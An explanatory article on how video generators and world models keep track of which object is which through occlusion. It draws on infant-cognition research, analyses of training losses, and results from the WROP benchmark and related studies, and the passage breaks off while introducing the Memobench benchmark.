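# Object identity persistence in video world models and video generators

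## What it means to keep track of which object is which

Object identity persistence means linking an object to its own earlier appearances as it moves, passes behind other things or leaves the view. Researchers study it in two overlapping kinds of model. A video generator produces video frames from text, an image or earlier frames. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often given the actions of a robot or other agent, and its predictions may be frames or internal features. Either can produce a future in which every frame looks plausible but two similar objects have swapped places without cause.

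Suppose three identical cups stand upside down on a table. Someone puts a ball under the middle one, and the cups then slide around one another and change places several times. A person who watched closely can say where the ball is at the end, which takes four abilities. The person must follow the visible moving cup, expect the hidden ball to go on existing under it, and update the ball's location as the cup moves. The person must also keep track of which cup is which, because the cups look alike and appearance can't show which one covers the ball. If a second, identical ball goes under another cup, the person must also keep track of which ball is which.

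A system can have some of these abilities without the others. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) starts from the difference between following a visible object and keeping any record of it once it is out of sight. Updating the location of a hidden object is harder still, and the psychologist Jean Piaget had a test for it. In the procedure described in *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance*, an adult puts an object into a container while a child watches, moves the container behind a screen, secretly removes the object there, and shows the child the empty container. A child who then looks behind the screen has worked out where the object is without seeing it left there. Piaget thought that only children at the end of the sensorimotor stage, which covers roughly the first two years of life, could do this.

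Object permanence means representing an object as still existing while it is out of sight. Identity persistence means keeping track of one particular object, so that no other object replaces it in the record, even one that looks the same. An *instance* is one particular object, as opposed to the category it belongs to. For example, "cup" names a category, and the cup with the ball under it is an instance. Occlusion occurs when another object, a container or a screen hides an object.

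When a ball goes out of sight, three claims about it can be tested separately: that it still exists, where it is, and which ball it is. If the ball moves while hidden and a model puts it back where it disappeared, the model is right that the ball exists but wrong about where it is. If two balls go under two cups and each comes out from under the other's cup, the model is right that both balls exist and that there is one under each cup, but wrong about which ball is where. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, list what the usual hidden-object tests examine: whether infants expect objects to continue to exist, keep their features and their place, and go on obeying physical regularities. The list does not include which object it is as a separate item. Psychologists study that question as object individuation, which Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) describe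 as dividing the world into discrete objects and keeping track of them over time.

### Why appearance does not settle identity

Two cups from the same box look the same but are different objects, so matching appearance is not sufficient for identity. Young children already act on this distinction. *Cognitive Metaphysics* describes an experiment in which children aged three to six brought a favourite toy animal to a laboratory and saw it go into a "duplication machine" that seemed to produce a perfect copy. Many chose the toy they took to be the original, and some would not let their toy near the machine.

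An object can change in appearance and remain the same object. A white cup painted blue is still the same cup. A loaf with a slice cut off is the same loaf, and a half-melted candle is the same candle, though its outline has changed.

The identity of an ordinary physical object depends mostly on its path. *Infants’ Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) gives the basic rules: one object cannot be in two places at once, two objects cannot fill the same space, and an object moves from place to place without gaps. If no continuous path joins two sightings, they must be of two different objects. Leslie and Kaldy (2001) call this path the object's unique "world line", a term from physics.

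An object's path does not always settle whether it is still the same object. Xu and Carey take from the philosopher Eli Hirsch the example of a junk car in a crusher. Its matter follows an unbroken path, but at some point the car no longer exists and only a lump of metal and plastic is left. They also give the example of a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, which is the same animal but not the same caterpillar. In both examples, "is it the same?" can be answered only after specifying "the same what?". Philosophers call a concept that supplies this standard, such as *car* or *animal*, a *sortal*. A candle that has melted into a puddle is the same wax but arguably no longer the same candle. The sortal also affects which changes an object can go through and remain the same: a plant can be larger next month and still be the same plant, but a chair that is suddenly larger is a different chair.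 Rigid cups, balls and boxes do not raise these difficulties, so their paths are enough to identify them.

### Kinds of error

Six errors recur in work on predicted and generated video.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | An object that should still be there is gone | All three cups lift and there is no ball |
| Sudden appearance | An object turns up with no path leading to it | A fourth cup stands on the table after the shuffle |
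| Morphing | An object turns into something of another shape or kind | A cup slides behind a box and comes out as a bowl |
| Duplication | One object becomes two or more | One ball went under the cup and two roll out |
| Identity swap | Two objects exchange places or attributes that should have stayed with each of them | A red and a blue ball go under separate cups and come out with their colours exchanged |
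| Replacement | Another member of the same category takes an object's place | A scuffed tennis ball rolls behind a box and a new one rolls out |

These errors are harder to tell apart than a table suggests, mainly because occlusion hides the moment at which the error happens. Xu and Carey identified this problem in older infant studies, in which a toy rabbit went behind a screen and a ball came out the other side. A surprised infant may have concluded that there are two toys, or may have noticed that the rabbit-shaped thing is now ball-shaped without thinking of a second object. A viewer of generated video also has to judge by the result, so it counts as morphing if an object of a different kind appears, and as replacement if a different object of the same kind appears.

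Some failures also combine two entries. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes objects that vanish behind an obstacle and come out at positions they could not have reached. This can be read as a disappearance followed by a sudden appearance, or as a single surviving object in the wrong place, and the frames alone give no reason to prefer either reading.

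An identity swap between objects that look exactly alike is hard to detect because it may not be visible in any single frame. An observer can detect the swap by following the objects' paths, but if the objects crossed out of sight, nobody can detect it from the video. Test designers avoid this problem by putting distinguishing marks on the objects or their containers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a pair of labelled boxes that change places.

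### Infants and object files

Many tests of video models descend from experiments on infants. Piaget had concluded that infants under about nine months treat a hidden object as if it no longer exists, because they do not search for it. But searching takes coordinated action, such as lifting a cloth and then grasping a toy, and young infants may be unable to do this even if they know the object still exists. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) measured looking instead of searching. They first showed 21 infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants grew bored. Then they put a yellow box behind the screen, so that the screen hid the box as it rose. In one event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the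 box were not there.

An infant with no record of the box should look longer at the shorter swing, because the full swing was already familiar. The infants instead looked longer at the full swing. To check whether they simply preferred larger movements, the experimenters repeated the test with 22 other infants, placing the box beside the screen where it did not block the swing. These infants showed no overall preference. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used a similar test with younger infants.

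The result concerns whether a box was there and where it was, not which box it was, as the apparatus makes clear. The experimenters produced the full swing by switching the lights between two matching stages on either side of a one-way mirror. In the control experiment, each stage had its own yellow box, so the infants saw two boxes in alternation, and the design depended on the infants taking them for the same box.

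Xu and Carey studied how many objects infants think are present, and on what evidence. In their first experiment, ten-month-olds faced two screens with a gap between them. A toy duck or a foam ball came out at the far left and went back, then an identical toy came out at the far right and went back. Nothing crossed the gap. When the screens moved aside, the infants looked longer at one toy (9.3 seconds on average) than at two (7.5 seconds). On trials without these movements, they had looked slightly longer at two. Since the toys were identical, only the break in the path could have indicated a second one.

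Their second experiment replaced the path evidence with a difference in appearance. A duck and a ball came out in turn from opposite sides of a single wide screen. Adults immediately infer that there are two toys, but the ten-month-olds gave no sign of doing so. They looked longer at two toys than at one (10.3 seconds against 7.3), as did infants who had seen no movements beforehand (11.7 against 8.3). Another group first saw the two toys side by side for a few seconds, and their preference did shift, as it should if infants expect two toys.

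Twelve-month-olds passed the version without the side-by-side view. Only 4 of 16 looked longer at two toys on the test trials, compared with 13 of 16 ten-month-olds. Xu and Carey note that the older infants may have used either shape or kind, since a bottle and a ball differ in both. Perhaps the most useful finding for the study of models was a by-product of their fourth experiment. Infants lost interest in the toys at the same rate whether or not they had seen them side by side. From this, Xu and Carey concluded that taking in an object's properties is separable from setting up a record of a distinct individual.

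In work on adults, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs called such a record an "object file" and proposed in 1992 that vision opens one for each thing it follows. In their experiments, a letter appeared briefly in each of two shapes. After the letters vanished, the shapes moved, and a letter appeared in one of them for the viewer to name. People named the letter faster when it reappeared in its original shape than in the other one, so it had evidently stayed attached to the moving shape. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, describe an object file as a perceptual representation that keeps referring to an object over time while holding information about its current and recent features. By that definition, two files can have identical contents and still be separate. Some video models have similar "slots," vectors that are each meant to describe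 one object.

Psychologists still disagree about the infant results. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* calls the processes behind longer looking "hotly debated" and treats simple stimulus differences as a possible explanation. *Why Not Just Features?* argues that infants could pass individuation tasks by noticing changes in features, without understanding that an object keeps its identity along a path. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size while an occluder opened to reveal an object or an empty spot, and reports success in the older group only.

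This dispute is less damaging to work on models than it looks, because that work borrows the design of the infant tests. Xie and Alanwar render pairs of scenes that differ only inside the hidden region, a stricter form of the infant method. Zhang and colleagues base one family of tasks on Baillargeon's occlusion displays, but the models must generate the continuation, whereas infants only watched one. The infant data are not evidence about what a trained network represents, and a model that fails where a ten-month-old fails may do so for different reasons.

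### The models and how a planner uses them

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to real clips, usually in a compressed form, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt, a picture or earlier frames. It typically generates all the frames of a short clip together. Zhang and colleagues count OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Veo 3.1 and the openly available Wan2.2 among the systems developed from this method.

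An autoregressive token model relies on a separate program, the tokenizer, to turn video into a string of discrete codes. The model then predicts each code from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a word. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 works this way. Xie and Alanwar report that its tokenizer compresses video eightfold in time and sixteenfold in space, so at the 7.5 frames per second of their test clips, one chunk of codes covers a little over a second.

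Latent predictors predict features, which are lists of numbers that represent video, instead of producing pictures. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, has an encoder that computes features for patches of video and a predictor that estimates the features of missing patches from those of visible ones. Training moves these estimates closer to the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for the missing patches. VideoMAE, which is often compared with V-JEPA 2, predicts the pixels of the missing patches.

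An action-conditioned world model also takes an action as input, such as a movement of a robot's gripper, and predicts what the scene will be like afterwards. It can be built on any of the designs above. V-JEPA 2-AC is the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2.

To predict further ahead than a single prediction covers, a model repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. Each step is *s*(t+1) = *f*(*s*(t), *a*(t)), where *s* is the state of the scene, *a* is an action and *f* is the model. After the first step, every *s* on the right-hand side is itself a prediction, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next. If two cups swap identities early in a rollout, all later steps start from the swapped arrangement.

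Robots can use rollouts to choose what to do. The user supplies a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome, such as a particular cup on a tray. Under model predictive control (MPC) the planner then goes through a cycle:

1. It observes the scene and proposes many candidate sequences of actions.
2. It uses the model to roll each sequence out for a fixed number of steps.
3. It measures how far each predicted end state lies from the goal image, usually as a distance between pixels or between features, and picks the sequence with the smallest distance.
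4. It executes only the first action or the first few, observes again and starts over.

The method's strength is the new observation in the last step, which replaces a predicted scene with a real one before errors accumulate. It corrects a cup's position as soon as the camera shows the cup. However, a single new frame of three identical cups doesn't show which one the ball went under, so that information has to come from a record of the earlier frames.

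## Why predicting frames can leave identity unsettled

A model learns to record which cup covers the ball only if the record helps lower the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real video. So it matters whether confusing two objects changes the frames, and by how much. The two-ball cases below are invented and simple enough to work out exactly.

### Two histories with the same frames

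Two identical balls roll towards each other and meet behind a screen. A moment later, one ball comes out on each side. Either the balls passed each other, or they collided and rolled back the way they came. Real balls that collide turn back when their surfaces touch, so they would come out slightly earlier than balls that pass, by the time a ball takes to roll its own diameter. If the collision itself delays the balls by exactly that time, the two histories produce identical frames.

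Suppose a function *R* turns a history of the scene into frames, and a loss *L*(*V̂*, *V*) compares a predicted video *V̂* with the real video *V*. In the example, *R*(crossed) = *R*(bounced) = *V*, so the loss is the same whichever history is true. A model that internally represents a crossing does no better or worse than one that represents a bounce or neither. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rendering function to define a video as physically coherent if there is a series of states that obeys the laws of motion and renders to its frames. Both the crossing and the bounce meet this condition.

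The problem remains when a model predicts features instead of pixels. An encoder computes a latent predictor's targets from the frames, so identical frames give identical targets.

Now suppose one ball has a small mark that covers 20 pixels of a 256 by 256 frame. If a model puts the mark on the wrong ball, 20 pixels lack the mark and 20 others wrongly show it, so 40 of the frame's 65,536 pixels are wrong, or 0.06%. Drawing a ball with a radius of 16 pixels one pixel too far to the side makes about 64 pixels wrong, half on each side of the ball. If the contrasts are similar, a loss averaged over pixels is higher for this shift than for the mistaken identity, even though few viewers would notice the shift.

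A model may still learn from a weak signal. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted six pretrained video generators to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. A pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. In the training videos, this effect amounted to only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and most of it came from the 1% of two-second windows with the widest swings. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six models reproduced the effect. The 0.74% isn't directly comparable with the 0.06% above, because it is a share of movement rather than pixels and is about twelve times as large. Still, the result is evidence against concluding that a model cannot learn something just because it contributes little to the loss.

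### Averages, coin flips and whole futures

Suppose instead that a red ball enters from the left and a blue one from the right, and that nothing in the earlier frames favours a crossing over a bounce. If they cross, the red ball leaves on the right and the blue one on the left. If they bounce, each leaves on the side where it entered.

A model that makes a single prediction and is scored by squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. In RGB, red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1), so their average is (½, 0, ½), a dark purple. The squared distance between red and blue is 2. A model that always predicts a crossing therefore has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1 for each pixel of a ball. The squared distance from purple to either colour is ½, so predicting two purple balls halves the expected error, even though purple balls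 never occur.

A model can avoid the purple by sampling, or picking one of the possible outcomes at random. Suppose it picks the colour at each exit independently, with equal chances of red and blue. Each exit then shows red half the time, which is the correct frequency, but half of the videos contain two balls of the same colour. In a video with two red balls, the red ball has been duplicated and the blue one has disappeared. The problem gets worse with more objects. With three balls of different colours and three exits, only 6 of the 27 equally likely combinations contain each colour once.

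The remaining option is to choose "crossed" or "bounced" once and colour both exits to match.

| Method | Expected squared error per ball pixel | How often one red and one blue ball come out |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two futures | 0.5 | Never |
| Choose a colour separately at each exit | 1 | Half the time |
| Choose one whole future | 1 | Always |

Squared error on the finished video is lowest for the average and equal for the other two methods. A loss based on probability separates those two, because choosing whole futures gives the actual outcome a probability of ½, while choosing each exit separately gives it only ¼. Training a model to make the real videos probable therefore encourages it to match the two exits. A coherent future is still the wrong one half the time, because the earlier frames did not determine which would happen.

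Diffusion models combine features from more than one row of the table. Their training also uses squared error, but the network makes a new estimate at each stage of removing noise. When the input is pure noise, its best estimate is the average of the possible futures. Once the partly denoised frames favour one future, later estimates can follow it. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that a single step of an ideal model returns the average, while an exact sampler draws from the full range of outcomes and has twice the expected squared error, the same ratio as in the table. They measured this with a version of the video generator Wan. With one to three steps, the squared error in the lamp's horizontal position was 1.1 to 1.5 times the unavoidable error given the inputs. With four to 40 steps, it was 2.0 to 2.4 times. They recommend few steps, which makes sense for a lamp whose motion the inputs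 almost fully determine, but would push the output towards purple for the red and blue balls.

Choosing what appears at each exit completely separately is an extreme case. The models that Kang and colleagues trained relate every patch of the video to every other patch, so what appears at one exit can affect what appears at the other. This kind of duplication should become more likely as that influence weakens.

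### When the frames do settle it

All of this assumes that the frames leave identity unsettled, but often they don't. If balls in the training videos always bounce off each other, a bounce is the only outcome to predict rather than one of two equally likely ones, so the average outcome is also a bounce.

Later frames can also provide the missing signal. In the labelled-box task of Zhang and colleagues, two boxes hold different objects, and the model must generate the part of the clip where the boxes reopen after changing places. A model that puts the objects in the wrong boxes gets two whole objects wrong, a far larger error than a misplaced mark, and a box's position alone doesn't reveal its contents. To lower the loss on the task's 10,000 training clips, a model has to keep track of which object is in which box while the boxes are closed. It can do this only if its input, or some memory,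 still covers the moment when the boxes closed, and otherwise it has to guess which object is in which box.

Distinctive objects strengthen the signal because swapping them makes more pixels wrong. A ball with a radius of 16 pixels covers about 800 pixels, so swapping a red ball and a blue one makes about 1,600 pixels wrong, 40 times as many as the misplaced mark. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) describes following one object for a long time as very challenging when all the objects share a shape and colour. Its model predicts the paths of objects rather than frames, and it succeeded even when objects collided and hid one another.

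Varied data matters because a model can otherwise rely on whatever usually happens. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem that uses physical rules instead of identities. A model sees half a second of motion that fits two different futures, and a separate demonstration video shows which collision rule applies. A model trained mostly on one rule might predict it even when the demonstration supports the other. Some reliance on frequency is correct. If crossings are 16 times as common as bounces, a bounce is the better guess only when the evidence is more than 16 times as likely under a bounce as under a crossing. It would be a mistake to keep predicting a crossing when the evidence is stronger than that.

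A low loss on frames does not guarantee that a model tracks identity, but training on frames can still teach it to. The same is true of predicting features. Xie and Alanwar find that V-JEPA 2 fills in hidden regions from neighbouring ones, but also that the information it keeps varies with the training data and with which parts of the video are hidden during training.

### Colour before shape

If differences that affect few pixels are weak signals, a model should be worst at preserving the properties that affect the fewest. Kang and colleagues ran relevant experiments in which they trained diffusion models of 22.5 million to 456 million parameters from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos. In the simplest videos, a coloured shape moves across a plain background at constant speed. The model receives the first three of 32 frames, enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest.

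Within the range of sizes and speeds in the training data, the models were nearly perfect. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had a velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for the measuring method on real simulator videos. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule.

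The experiments set pairs of properties against each other to find out what counts as "closest" for a model. In one test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, and the test videos began with a blue ball or a red square. Although the first three frames showed the model both colour and shape, it kept only the colour in all 1,400 test cases. Immediately after those frames, the blue ball became a blue square and the red square became a red ball.

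The other pairs of attributes worked in the same way. A model trained on small red balls and large blue ones kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases. Models also kept size rather than shape, velocity rather than shape, colour rather than velocity, and size rather than velocity. The order from best preserved to worst is therefore colour, size, velocity, shape. It stayed the same when Kang and colleagues replaced the component that compresses the video with the one from CogVideo, another video generator.

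Some of these preferences are much weaker than others. When the tests used a continuous range of values instead of two extremes, models usually kept both size and velocity, with a slight preference for size near the ends of the range. Size shifted only slightly when it conflicted with colour, while speed changed a lot when velocity conflicted with colour. The drift disappeared when all the balls in the training and test videos were red, so the conflict with colour caused it.

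Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a ball into a square of the same width adds only the corners, which equal about 27% of the ball's area, while changing its colour affects the whole ball. They tested this with a ring, since turning a ring into a ball means filling in its centre. The model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

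The size test fits this explanation less well. Doubling a small ball's radius from 0.7 to 1.4 adds three times its original area, so it affects more pixels than changing its colour would, but the models kept the colour. Kang and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. The relevant distances may be between compressed codes, and these need not depend on how many pixels change.

The results suggest one way morphing can arise. The model continues the video as if it were a training example with the same colour, and the blue ball takes on that example's shape. The change is not a failure to remember something out of sight, because nothing hides the ball and its shape is clear in the three frames the model receives. Kang and colleagues think this matching by colour may be why general video generators have trouble preserving shape.

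They found other identity errors in more crowded scenes, where a red ball and four other objects, each of a different type chosen from eight, fell and collided. In one video a ball vanished and reappeared elsewhere two frames later, in another a bar split in two, and in a third a large ball and a small one collided and exchanged positions. When the training set grew from 6 combinations of objects to 60, the share of videos that human judges called physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10% on combinations the model had not seen. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

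These experiments have several limits. None of the conflict tests required a model to tell apart two objects that shared all four properties (colour, size, velocity and shape). Colour predicted shape perfectly in the training videos, whereas red things in ordinary video come in every shape, so ordinary video gives a model less basis for inferring one from the other. The models were also much smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues trained on their object-permanence tasks, which has 16 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the largest here. Kang and colleagues did fine-tune one pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, on a ball moving at constant speed. Its error was still far higher outside the training range (0.908) than inside it (0.051), but this tested speeds and sizes, not colour against shape.

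### Newer results on imitation

Two papers from 2026 also found that diffusion models do badly outside their training range. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and found that the models generalized only slightly beyond those sizes. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator as Kang and colleagues. For a ball moving at constant speed, a standard diffusion model had a position error of 0.081 inside the training range and 0.705 outside it.

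Li, Liu and colleagues also built a model that did not have this weakness, with errors of 0.044 and 0.046. It reduces each frame to a set of coordinates, calculates their velocity and acceleration, and uses a network only to predict how the acceleration changes. After training on red balls moving from left to right, it correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left. The square probably stayed a square because the model makes each new frame by warping the last one it was given, rather than redrawing the object from memory. The scenes contained only one or two simple objects.

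The lamp experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues more directly challenge the idea that video models imitate the nearest training example. Their training videos showed pendulums with effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and they tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. If the models had copied the nearest training case, the lamps would have swung at the rate of a 0.81-metre or 1.51-metre pendulum. In the four models they assessed this way, the typical swing instead matched a length below 0.81 metres for the shorter pendulum and above 1.51 metres for the longer one.

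Pretraining seems to be why some models kept objects separate in an unfamiliar scene. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two further models on the same videos without a pretrained generator, and these fitted the familiar cases more closely than Wan did. Every training video showed a single object in the centre. Given a scene with three hanging objects, both of these models merged them into one central object, while all six pretrained models kept all three. The models in the conflict tests also had no pretrained generator, so their tendency to turn balls into squares may come as much from narrow training as from the frame loss. The lamp tests can't settle this, because they measured how objects swing and did not put colour and shape in conflict.

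## Occlusion tests of video generators

An occlusion test hides an object from view, unlike the lamp and colour experiments, in which the objects stayed visible. A researcher prepares a scene in which an object goes behind a screen, into a container or out of the camera's view. They give a video generator the start of the scene and compare its continuation with what should have happened. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems.

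The labelled-box task belongs to a benchmark of this kind called WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence). Zhang and colleagues wrote 150 small programs for Blender, a 3D animation package, each of which can produce thousands of versions of one scene. Sixty programs test solidity, for example whether a ball stops at a wall. The other 90 test object permanence and fall into three families:

- In 26 tasks, a moving object passes behind something. It should come out on the far side with the same identity, size and direction.
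- In 29 tasks, a curtain, shutter or other cover hides a still arrangement of objects. When the cover opens, the arrangement should be unchanged.
- In 35 tasks, a container holds the object and may stay still, turn, move or change places with other containers. The object should go wherever its container goes.

Each clip has 120 frames and lasts five seconds. A model receives the first 60 frames and a written prompt, and generates a continuation. The other 60 frames are the target, and the decisive event always occurs in them. Zhang and colleagues animated the motion themselves instead of computing it with a physics simulator. This let them choose the exact frame at which an object disappears, but it makes the clips' physical accuracy depend on the animators. The exam has 300 questions, two from each program.

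### Three tasks that depend on identity

In the labelled-box task, the input half ends while the two closed boxes are still changing places. A model that leaves each object on its original side of the table would show both objects in the wrong boxes. The marks on the boxes make this error visible, but they also make the task easier, because a model can link each object to the mark on its box instead of following the box's path. Zhang and colleagues use the task to illustrate their design and report no separate results for it, so it is unclear how often models make this error.

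In another task, three balls of different colours travel along parallel lanes into a tunnel and should come out in the same lanes. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball and didn't keep the balls in their proper lanes. The extra ball is a duplication if it copies one of the other three, and a sudden appearance otherwise. This task could reveal a swap, but a model can avoid one by continuing each colour in a straight line. In a related task, a red ball and a blue ball roll towards each other and cross inside a tunnel, which is closer to the puzzle of the two balls that may cross or bounce.

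The rotating-cup task uses three identical cups, so a model cannot tell them apart by appearance. The cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. The turntable rotates by 180 degrees, and the model must then lift the cup that started at the front and is now at the back. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generated the rotation correctly but lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball under it, an error that is not visible in any single frame.

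Zhang and colleagues infer that Seedance 2.5 remembers a spot on the turntable as the ball's location and does not link the ball to a particular cup. The video fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the model keeps no record of the ball, shows the nearest cup being lifted, and draws a ball there because lifted cups in such scenes usually reveal something.

A wrong count at the end of a WROP clip does not by itself show that a model lost an object while it was hidden, because some errors have little to do with hiding. In one solidity task, a cue ball rolls towards a rack of six balls in plain view. Gemini Omni Flash showed twelve or more balls from its first frames, before any collision, and the purple ball at the front of the rack vanished when the cue ball struck it. In another task, a screen slides in front of three objects. Seedance 2.5 drew the screen over an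 empty part of the scene while the objects stayed partly visible beside it. When the screen moved away, the three objects appeared from the empty area.

### The ranking of 14 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models with three kinds of interface. Continuation models extend the input clip from its end. Reference-to-video models use the clip as a guide and generate the whole event from scratch. Edit models repaint the clip frame by frame, so their output covers the same time span as the input.

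Twenty raters saw the input clip and the prompt, then two unlabelled continuations, and chose the better one or "about the same". They made 361 comparisons between different models. The Bradley–Terry statistical method converted these results into a rating for each model on the Elo scale used in chess, with an average of 1,500. A model *d* points ahead of another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead.

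The last three columns give each model's rank in the three permanence families.

| Model | Interface | Elo | 95% interval | Moving objects | Covered objects | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Reference | 1723.6 | 1629–1865 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| MiniMax H3 | Reference | 1723.6 | 1645–1838 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| PWM-WROP | Continuation | 1679.5 | 1604–1782 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Reference | 1649.6 | 1554–1752 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
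| Runway Aleph 2 | Edit | 1518.3 | 1425–1622 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Wan-VACE 14B | Edit | 1506.7 | 1430–1591 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Edit | 1492.5 | 1404–1573 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Kling O3 Pro | Edit | 1471.3 | 1404–1534 | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| Grok Imagine | Continuation | 1457.0 | 1363–1555 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continuation | 1453.4 | 1364–1546 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Cosmos3 Super | Edit | 1409.2 | 1318–1489 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
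| LTX-2.3 Dev | Edit | 1398.9 | 1298–1482 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| HY-OmniWeaving | Edit | 1268.5 | 1159–1344 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continuation | 1248.0 | 1137–1316 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The top four models scored clearly higher than the rest, but the intervals are too wide to rank those four, or most of the models in the middle of the table. Seedance 2.5, which lifted the wrong cup, came fourth on containers and first on moving objects, so a striking error in one video is weak evidence of how often a model makes that error.

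Each model took part in only 50 to 52 comparisons. The 361 comparisons average 2.4 per task across 150 tasks, far too few to score any model on the rotating cups alone. Even for a whole permanence family, each model averaged only about a dozen comparisons.

The rating instructions also limit what the scores mean. Raters gave one overall verdict on how well a continuation matched the prompt, how natural its motion was, and whether it respected object permanence. For permanence, they were instructed to look for objects that vanish, appear from nowhere, pass through barriers, or change in colour, shape or number. If two objects swap boxes, none of these errors occurs, because both objects come out intact. A careful rater might still have penalised the swap as implausible, but this can't be determined from the scores. The ratings are also relative, so the better of two wrong continuations wins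 its comparison, and an Elo of 1,724 doesn't show what share of a model's continuations were correct.

Differences between the models' interfaces also complicate the comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that an edit model's output cannot show events after the end of the input, which the exam requires. Six of the seven edit models scored between 1,399 and 1,518, and one of them produced the fourth ball in the tunnel task. Reference-to-video models can restage the scene to their advantage, but they may lose the original arrangement. The ranking compares products as people can use them, so it may reflect their interfaces as much as their ability to keep track of objects.

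### What fine-tuning achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained PWM-WROP, a 16-billion-parameter model, on their own tasks. They started with NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos3-Nano, left its architecture unchanged and trained it for one pass through 1.5 million clips, 10,000 from each program. PWM-WROP ranked first among the four continuation models with an Elo of 1679.5, about 222 points ahead of Grok Imagine, which corresponds to winning 78% of comparisons. In the tunnel task, all three balls came out in their own lanes, and in the turntable task, the correct cup was lifted.

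It did this with frames of only 320 by 192 pixels, while most of its competitors produced video at 720p or 1080p. The low resolution probably led raters to score it lower, though blur can also hide small faults.

The raters never saw continuations from the original Cosmos3-Nano, so it is harder to tell how much of the result came from the fine-tuning. The related Cosmos3 Super scored 1409.2, but it is a different model with an editing interface. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the lead over other continuation models to training alone, because the architectures differ.

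A bigger problem with reading the score as evidence of general object tracking is that PWM-WROP's training clips came from the same 150 programs as the exam. The exam clips were new samples, but PWM-WROP had already seen every scene design in training, while the other 13 models had not trained on them at all. In the rotating-cup task as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the ball starts under the front cup and the turntable rotates by 180 degrees, so the correct cup is always the one at the back. A model that trains on thousands of such clips can learn to lift the back cup without tracking the ball.

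How serious this is depends on how much the samples from one program differ. Zhang and colleagues write in one passage that several things vary, including the number of objects, their paths and the timing of contacts, but in another that the random seed changes colour, material and lighting while the geometry and mechanism stay fixed. If the second description holds for most tasks, PWM-WROP was tested on samples well within its training range, where Kang and colleagues found their much smaller models nearly perfect. Training on some of the programs and testing on the rest would show how far the skill carries over to new programs.

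Familiarity with the scene designs can't fully explain these results, though. PWM-WROP also trained on the collision tasks but ranked only eighth on them, compared with first on covered objects and third in both other permanence families. If familiarity were enough, the model should have done well on all six families. However, the collision rank is based on five or six comparisons, so it may be partly chance.

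### Objects that change while out of view

In WROP's permanence tasks, hidden objects move or stay put but don't otherwise change. Real objects often change while out of view, as when a candle burns down or a glass fills under a running tap. Two other benchmarks interrupt the view during such a process, so they test whether a model tracks an object's state as well as its existence, location and identity.

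*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 reference clips in which a target object is visible, leaves the view as the camera turns, and comes back into view. Of these, 196 were made in Unreal Engine, a game engine, where the target follows a set path while an observer turns away and back. The other 164 are real recordings of 30 processes such as dissolving, burning and pouring. Clips with a full U-turn have the longest average absence, at 113 frames, or just under two seconds. Ten models received the first frame and a text prompt, and seven of them also received instructions for moving the camera.

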